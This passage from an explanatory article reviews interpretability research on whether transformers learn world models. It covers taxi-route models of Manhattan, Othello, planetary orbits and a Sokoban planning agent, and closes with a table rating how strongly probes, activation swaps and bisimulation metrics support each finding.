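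When they strengthened the correct position signal throughout, the compression score rose from 0.524 to 0.691. This supports their explanation but still leaves many failures. Finding the same intersection after two histories also doesn't show that the model has discarded every other difference between those histories. The more pessimistic conclusion of Vafa and colleagues holds up well for the model trained on shortest paths, where only 12.7% of intersections reached 90% accuracy and a probe found the correct next intersection in 23.5% of cases.

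Someone looking only at distances between latent states could easily misjudge the model trained on random walks. Its activations are more similar for intersections with the same legal moves than for intersections close to each other on the map. Two intersections at opposite ends of Manhattan can therefore have similar latent states, even though the model distinguishes them. Beckmann and colleagues argue that this similarity is useful, because a model that confuses two intersections with the same legal moves will still make a legal turn.

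Training methods can make these representations more consistent. Beckmann and colleagues compared two smaller models, one trained with an additional self-prediction loss. A probe found the correct next intersection in 94.8% of cases in that model and 81.9% in the other. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) measures how similar a model's activations are when different routes with the same goal reach the same position. The similarity rose when training required the model to predict several steps ahead, and it rose much less for routes with different goals or positions. This is evidence that the model groups histories correctly, but it doesn't show whether the model uses the groups.

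Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested use in another way, by examining how a trained model generalises from new data. They assigned a random label, 0 or 1, to each state of a small world such as the board game Othello, and trained the model further on a few examples. A model that generalises by state should give the same label to two histories that lead to the same state, and often different labels to histories that lead to different states. Instead, the models tended to generalise according to which moves were legal next.

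They found a similar gap in physics. A transformer predicted the orbits of planets well, but when they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its answers implied a law of gravity nothing like Newton's. One can predict an orbit from its shape without representing any force, just as one can choose the right action without representing its consequences. However, poor generalisation doesn't prove that the information is missing. In the taxi model, the similarities between activations mostly reflect which moves are legal, but the activations also encode the individual intersections. A little further training might pick up only the dominant pattern.

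### What each kind of evidence supports

The table shows how strongly each kind of evidence supports each of the four possible findings, assuming the experiment includes suitable controls.

| Evidence | Distinguishes the right states | Contains information about the dynamics | Uses that information | Predicts consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent groups match the bisimilar states | Yes | Only which states behave alike | No | No |
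| Latent distances match the bisimulation metric | Yes, if bisimilar states also share a latent state | Partly, but not which action has which effect | No | No |
| A simple probe recovers the next state | Yes, where the next states differ | Yes | No | No |
| Swapping part of the latent state changes behaviour as expected | Yes, for the states tested | No | Only the distinction between states | No |
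| Equivalent histories allow the same continuations, and different ones don't | Yes | Yes, for the continuations tested | Yes | No |
| Decoded plans form, change when they would fail, and steer the agent | Yes, where the plans depend on them | Yes | Yes | Yes |

"No" means only that the evidence doesn't settle whether the agent has the ability. The lookup policy satisfies the first row and passes the swapping test without containing a usable model of the dynamics. The Sokoban agent satisfies the last row, although nobody has compared its latent distances with a bisimulation metric.

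The last row is also the most demanding, because the researchers had to guess which concepts a planning agent would use. In Sokoban, they could guess these from the board. Where nobody knows what a plan would look like, a behavioural metric can at least help researchers choose experiments. It identifies pairs of states that look different but lead to the same future, for which a swap should have no effect. It also identifies pairs that look alike but lead to different futures, for which a swap should have an effect.
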